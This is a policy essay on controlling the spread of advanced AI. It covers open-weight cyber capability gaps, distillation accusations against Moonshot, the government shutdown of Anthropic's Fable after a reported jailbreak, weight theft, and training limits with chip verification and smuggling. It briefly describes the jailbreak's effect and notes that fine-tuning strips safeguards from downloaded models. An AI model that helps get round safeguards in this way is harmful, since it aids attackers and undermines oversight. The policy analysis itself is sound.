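A person who wants a dangerous ability doesn't need a leaked model if an open-weight model already has it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack ability. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

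AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. It first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a gap of four months.

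The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

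The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI cautioned that its estimate might not apply to later models, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the strongest American models. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. The average for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier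 US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited fully enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3's result doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind in time, because the two studies measured different things. The first measured how long open models took to match closed ones, which was four to seven months. The second compared K3's scores with those of the newest closed models and gave no estimate in months. Suppose the best closed model scored 30% in February and 76% in April. An open model that scored 32% in July would have matched February's model about five months later, even though it scored 44 points less than April's.

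K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which remain active for the public, so the difference between what K3 and a closed model will do for an ordinary attacker may be smaller than the table suggests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an independent evaluation by Irregular, likewise found K3 much more capable than GLM-5.2 but unable to solve any of the evaluation's hardest challenges.

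On general tests, K3 was much closer to the best American models. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. K3 did less well on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, scoring 23.4% compared with 28.6% for Fable 5 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that a text ranking by Arena, an AI evaluation company, put K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

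The Axios headline overstated the case, given the results in cybersecurity and physics. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July. But on many ordinary tasks, a model anyone could download was only a few months behind the best closed ones.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a competitor's hosted model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include worked reasoning, the new model can learn from those steps too. The developer never sees the competitor's weights, much as the volunteers who built unofficial servers for *World of Warcraft* never saw the publisher's server software. Companies also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

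Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to send more than 16 million queries to its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, nearly 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to Ynet's *Anthropic claims Chinese firms copied Claude model used by Pentagon*. If the answers to Moonshot's queries averaged 2,000 tokens and were priced at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $170,000 in total.

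Those answers would contain 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of the 40 trillion assumed in the training estimate. That is too little text to train a model like K3 from scratch, but it could be very useful in post-training, where a few million good examples can teach a model how to approach difficult tasks. Distillation therefore reduces the first-copy cost of an advanced model, although the developer still has to train a capable model of its own.

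Distillation also depends on what the hosted model will answer, so it yields few examples of anything the provider blocks, whereas someone who steals the weights can try to remove the safeguards. The provider can also look for suspicious accounts and close them.

### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic had released Fable the month before, and Moonshot had released K3 the previous week (Nusca 2026). That would have left too little time to train K3 from the start on Fable's answers, though perhaps enough to use them in the last stages of post-training.

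Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers pointed out the lack of public evidence for the accusation, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation, citing the short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, published in translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

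The Decoder suggests that K3's test results support the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such help. That could explain why K3 does well at ordinary programming but poorly at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder also considers K3's weaker results in mathematics a possible sign of distillation, but Anthropic has no similar reason to block mathematics questions. Earlier open models also trailed in cybersecurity, so K3's weakness there is only slight evidence about how Moonshot trained it.

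In a joint advisory on September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies did this partly by buying subscriptions in bulk and using unofficial resellers (Santage, *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

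Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, but they can also see their own customers' queries, so their accusations deserve some weight. Moonshot quite likely collected many answers from American models, but it is much less clear how many it used to train K3, or how much they improved it. Outsiders can't check, because Moonshot has not disclosed its training data. Distillation also can't account for K3's internal design, because a model's answers don't reveal how it is built.

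Moonshot still depends heavily on chips, however much it learned from Claude. It usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

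## Can trained model weights be kept from spreading?

Moonshot can't take back Kimi K3, because anyone has been able to download its weights since July 27, 2026. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic was able to switch off two of its models for every customer in a single evening because it had never published their weights. A government can act through the developer until the weights are published, and the main danger before then is theft. Afterward, it can act only on the people who host, sell or use the copies.

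### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the US government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the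 threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order's licence requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

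Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. If she and Anthropic are right, the order removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic tested only the abilities in Amazon's report, not everything a variation on the technique might have unlocked.

Politics may also have played a part. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites only anonymous sources for another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

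The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed Mythos's licence requirement for selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The partners included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the letter offered no exemptions for Fable.

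On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could apply this change to every user at once because no user had a copy of the model.

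### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost access to Fable for about two and a half weeks. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that one customer, the legal technology company Legion, said each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. Legion was suing the government, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm, and Fable had been available for only three days before customers lost it.

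Anthropic lost sales and some of its reputation for reliability. It warned in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The financial damage may have been mostly temporary. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated that lifting the controls undid half to three-quarters of the harm the ban had done to FutureSearch's pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic.

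*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the shutdown also damaged trust among AI users around the world, and that this will be hard to repair. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model free of "the risk of export controls". Nobody can train an advanced model overnight, so the shutdown did not create these models, though it may have affected the timing and marketing of their releases.

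Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models have grown on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models. They went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The shutdown can't explain much of that growth, because Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote less than three weeks after it. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the shutdown to help Chinese developers in future.

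The order also prevented some of Anthropic's engineers from using their company's models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American developers are foreign-born. The proportion locked out was probably much lower, because foreign-born citizens and permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals.

### Is remote access an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department imposed the June order through an "is informed" letter, which allows the department to require a licence from one company immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

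Model weights fit these rules fairly well, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights alone would have affected only some of its employees. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as some software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this could justify blocking all foreign users only if the model's safeguards could not reliably prevent the dangerous answers.

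The claim that using a hosted model is an export is more doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it. The June letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

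The government could reply that distillation lets customers extract some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. This is a good legal argument, but it may understate the practical risk, because reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, whereas a competitor can collect millions of a model's answers automatically.

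In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that many legislators doubted existing law already covered such use. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export powers.

No court has settled the question. Legion asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

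The government has gained influence over other releases without a ruling. On the day the government partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By October, the administration had adopted but not published a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. As with encryption in the 1990s, large companies with much to lose tend to obey even when the legal basis is disputed.

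### Stealing the weights

Switching off a hosted model stops its use only if nobody else has the weights. In 2024, the American think tank RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

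| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | People and time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur | one person for several days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | a professional hacker seeking an easy target | one person for several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | a criminal group, or an employee | ten people for several months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | a leading intelligence service's routine operation | 100 people for a year | up to $10 million |
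| 5 | a leading intelligence service's top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | up to $1 billion |

Even a $10 million theft would cost only 1% as much as a $1 billion training run. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching level 5 would probably take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

Companies disclose only some of their precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. These measures were meant to stop criminal groups, but not the most capable governments.

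A limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than anything a model normally sends out. K3's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, equivalent to about 175 million answers of 2,000 tokens, or eight kilobytes, each. Copying a file that size takes about three hours at a gigabit per second, but 13 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower rate gives security staff far more time to notice the transfer, though the limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

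Commercial success makes a model's weights harder to protect. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping weights on few systems and giving few people access, but a popular model needs many servers. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Running a model in several companies' data centres can expose its weights to more staff and more software, and a leak could come from any of them.

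An intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself, so most criminals would not get them. The developer could shut down its own service but not the stolen copy.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of a language model began with authorised copies. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

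Approving each researcher gave Meta some control over who first received the weights, but almost none over what those researchers did with them. If it had approved 1,000 people, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the weights on, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%.

People could also run and modify the model at little expense. The smallest LLaMA model had about seven billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces this to 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Within two weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the model on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training a version to follow instructions.

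Meta's restrictions on the original LLaMA weights lasted about a week, and within five months, in July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of a better model, Llama 2. K3 is far larger than LLaMA, so a leaked model of its size would initially have fewer users.

### Why recall fails

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first American export control on model weights, a category called 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but only if their developers had not published the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that published weights were exempt because a model's global distribution cannot be contained after publication. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and it does not enforce 4E091.

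The exemption was practical, but it meant that a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. Few companies would do this with a model they hoped to sell, but a company that wanted as many users as possible might.

Suppose a government ordered the deletion of a model with a million copies in circulation and destroyed 99.9% of them. A thousand copies would remain. If the number then doubled every week, it would return to a million in ten weeks.

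Online services could use digital fingerprints to search for known model files, as they do for illegal images. But changing a single parameter changes a file's exact fingerprint, and people routinely compress and retrain open models. Less exact matching might recognise some altered versions, but it wouldn't find copies on private drives.

The developer can't repair a dangerous model once someone else has downloaded a copy. *Beyond the Binary* explains that users can bypass a model's built-in safeguards with fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable because every request passed through servers it controlled, but someone running a downloaded model can leave such a classifier out.

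### What governments can still control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they target the right chokepoints. Companies that host open models are one possible chokepoint. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table".

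A hosting ban would affect small users of large models most. Suppose each employee of a company asks K3 fifty long questions a day, 250 days a year, at Moonshot's price of six cents each. A company with 20 employees pays $15,000 a year. If nobody could offer K3 as a service, that company would need its own server, and the chips alone would cost about $320,000. A company with 1,000 employees pays $750,000 a year, which is more than the chips for two such servers would cost.

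Users could also turn to hosts abroad, unless the government blocked those hosts or payments to them. Britain's experience with pirate sites suggests that blocking many hosts would deter some users, but blocking only one would not. A hosting ban would also become less effective as smaller models gained similar abilities.

A ban on business use would reach companies that run a model themselves. Most large firms would probably comply, since they have auditors and insurers to satisfy and reputations to protect, but criminals and hobbyists could ignore the ban. A company also may not know which model is inside the software it buys. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers models built on them.

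Procurement rules limit what a government and its suppliers may use. They are easier to enforce because companies must accept them to win contracts, and they can protect sensitive government data. They do little to stop misuse by anyone else, and government purchases might not influence other buyers, as happened with the Clipper chip.

Of these measures, only testing before release can stop a dangerous open model from spreading at all. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for every model, whatever its country of origin. Under an American executive order signed in June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

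For open weights, testers should also examine a version without safeguards, because some users will remove them. They also need to be more certain of their results, because a developer can't withdraw released weights, as it could a hosted model, if someone discovers a danger that the tests missed. Offering a hosted version first would help. Moonshot did this with K3 for 11 days, but a longer delay would give outsiders more time to find problems while the company could still keep the weights private.

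A testing requirement works only if developers obey it. The United States could bar American companies from hosting an untested Chinese model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one. If several developers can make equally dangerous models, the least cautious one effectively decides whether such a model is published.

Governments could also restrict the hardware needed to run large models. This would limit large services more than small-scale private use, because someone who needs only a few answers can accept a slow machine. Eight chips are enough to run K3, and many universities and ordinary businesses have legitimate uses for that many. A limit low enough to prevent private use would affect them too.

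### China's rules

China already requires developers to pass a security assessment and file their models with the country's internet regulator before offering them to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This review gives the government a chance to stop a release, although the assessments also serve to control political content.

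A Chinese draft of October 2026 would regulate the overseas deployment of restricted models, but not foreigners' access to them through programming interfaces. The American order in June did almost the reverse, treating remote use as an export even though the weights stayed in the United States.

The Chinese distinction between moving a model to a foreign data centre and serving foreigners from China makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the weights. Moving the model exposes it to foreign courts, police and thieves, while a company that hosts it in China can still cut off foreign users. But hosting it in China does not prevent distillation or stop foreign users from getting dangerous help from the model.

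### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, some American officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips used to run open models.

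Supporters of open models also have arguments that don't depend on those interests. Tech Policy Press says open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses. Just Security argues that many governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own or rely on closed ones. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models.

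That argument is strongest against a ban on American open models alone. It does not show that publishing a particular model is safe. Tech Policy Press also considers a ban a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to open weights for a different reason. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, and he expects that a world that depends on them will end up with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The economic reasoning is plausible. A company that spends $1 billion on training has to earn $200 million a month to recover the cost if a free model catches up after five months, but only about $83 million a month if that takes a year.

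Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. It favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and says companies that provide access are often best placed to act against misuse. Investment has not collapsed so far. Anthropic's spending on computing grew enormously while open models were only months behind, though it might have grown faster without them.

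Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. For an open model, the assessment would have to come before publication, because no later order could withdraw the weights. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so such a rule would restrict Anthropic less than it would a company that publishes weights, though the danger Amodei describes could still be real.

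Some critics think history shows that such controls will fail. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI. Reddie makes the more limited claim that attempts to control digital technology perfectly have rarely worked. Foreigners could get copies of strong encryption despite the encryption controls, which supports both arguments on this point, but the controls kept it out of most ordinary software for years.

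AI controls may not achieve as long a delay. If open models remain only months behind closed ones, keeping one model secret will delay the spread of its capabilities by only those months, unless the controls also slow the developers who are catching up. A few months could still be enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but only if defenders get access to the model first.

### Are weights speech?

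An American law that restricted the publication of weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Its opponents could cite the encryption cases, in which an appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects source code. But programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numerical parameters, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than like speech.

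Model weights are arguably speech, because researchers publish them so that others can study and reproduce their work, and because a model can reflect its developer's choices about what it should say. A court could protect weights as speech and still uphold a narrow restriction supported by strong evidence of danger.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The first appeals ruling in *Bernstein*, later withdrawn, suggests two: a firm deadline for each decision and a way to challenge a refusal in court. A system for model weights could also publish standards for what counts as too dangerous.

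## Is training easier to control than weights?

A limit on training applies before there are any weights to leak or publish. Training is also more like enriching uranium than copying a file, because it takes a lot of specialised equipment, electricity and time at a few sites. A government might prohibit training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, the figure in the Biden administration's export rule. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, as in the estimate for Kimi K3, a run of that size needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At two kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, the run would draw 58 megawatts. By comparison, the finished K3 can run on as few as eight chips.

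A single training run can supply any number of users, whereas an enrichment plant has to repeat its work for every bomb. Inspectors who discover a secret training run after it has finished are therefore too late.

### Four traits of AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four traits make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients and products of AI. They rate computing power and finished models as follows.

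| Trait | Computing power | A trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | high | low |
| Excludable (an owner can keep others from using it) | high | medium |
| Quantifiable | high | low |
| Made by few suppliers | high | high |

Large training sites are much easier to detect than a small centrifuge plant. According to Sastry and colleagues, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a prohibited model, running a model for customers or doing work unrelated to AI.

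Chips are excludable because whoever has one can cut off everyone else's access, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. A cloud company therefore keeps control over the customers it rents chips to, while a company that sells chips loses that control on delivery.

Counting chips should be easier than measuring uranium, because chips come in whole numbers and have known speeds. But chips are harder to trace, because they give off no detectable radiation, a fake can look just like a real one, and many ordinary businesses have a lawful reason to own them. Still, a large training run needs thousands of chips, so losing track of a few servers matters much less than losing 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

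The supply chain is also very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia once designed more than 90% of the chips for AI data centres, but it now has more competition. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100s.

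China is trying to build a separate supply chain. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States. That difference makes American controls effective for now, but they also give China a strong reason to close the gap.

### How a training limit would work

The law would first set a threshold, the number of calculations above which a developer needs permission. A developer can estimate its total before training, because the total depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of training data. Dario Amodei's June proposal for outside assessments of new models included a threshold of this kind, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

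Next, the authorities would need to know who has enough chips to exceed the threshold. Manufacturers could register each chip and its buyer, and owners could report when they move, sell or scrap one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also recommends adding geolocation to chips through their firmware, the software built into them. For example, a computer at a known location could send the chip a request that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. That could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but it would fail if somebody extracted the chip's secret key and used another computer to reply.

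Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, where they could test a random sample of the servers. If 5% of the servers were fakes, testing 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would have to make each server they tested do some work, because a count alone would include the fakes.

The hardest step is checking what the chips have been used for. Inspectors could compare a site's capacity with the work its owner has declared, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's uranium with its records. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 5% of its capacity over 100 days is unexplained. That equals 5,000 chips running for the whole period, enough for 1.7 × 10^25 calculations, or about two-thirds of the estimate for K3. The chips may have been idle, so the inspectors would need better evidence.

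Baker's study of nuclear inspections draws on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for obtaining that evidence. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the run. The inspectors could then verify a long run by repeating only short sections of it to check that each snapshot led to the next.

Baker estimates that direct inspection costs for large AI data centres would be similar to or lower than those governments accept for nuclear safeguards. The estimate is rough and assumes that engineers develop affordable checks that don't expose a company's data or software. Governments may also be less willing to pay for AI inspections, since in 2023 they generally considered AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons. Secrecy seems manageable to Baker because nearly all countries disclose the locations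 of their nuclear power facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all developed from weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A crisis might create the political will for a strict limit on AI training, but governments would still need time to train inspectors and test equipment.

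Hendrycks and colleagues think states could also restrain one another without a treaty. They expect a state that fears a rival's AI project to sabotage it, through anything from a cyberattack on the training run to a physical attack on the data centre. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the threat already exists. Data centres are large and vulnerable targets, but the threat of attack could also make chips harder to track. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the attacks on its enrichment plants, and a state that expected an attack on its data centres would have good reason to hide its chips or spread them out.

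### What have chip export controls achieved?

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls limit who can have chips, not what people train on them, but they are the best available evidence about whether governments can keep track of the hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two methods. For the first, it started with indictments and news reports of missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales.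 The methods gave similar results, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

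The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 on the defendants' instructions. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When inspectors visited, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of dummy servers. Security cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

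One of the three defendants, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on November 12, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. In August, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. In October, American authorities arrested the head of a Californian company in a case involving another $300 million of servers, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

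*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the smugglers bought the chips legally from American suppliers and diverted them later. On November 16, the Commerce Department responded by requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. That may be a serious gap, because a CBS News investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

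The controls have not made smuggling very expensive. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips can sell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price, whereas the price of cocaine rises about tenfold between Colombia and Miami. One reason may be that reselling the chips is legal in China, so smugglers face little risk once across the border. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips in other countries without breaking American law.

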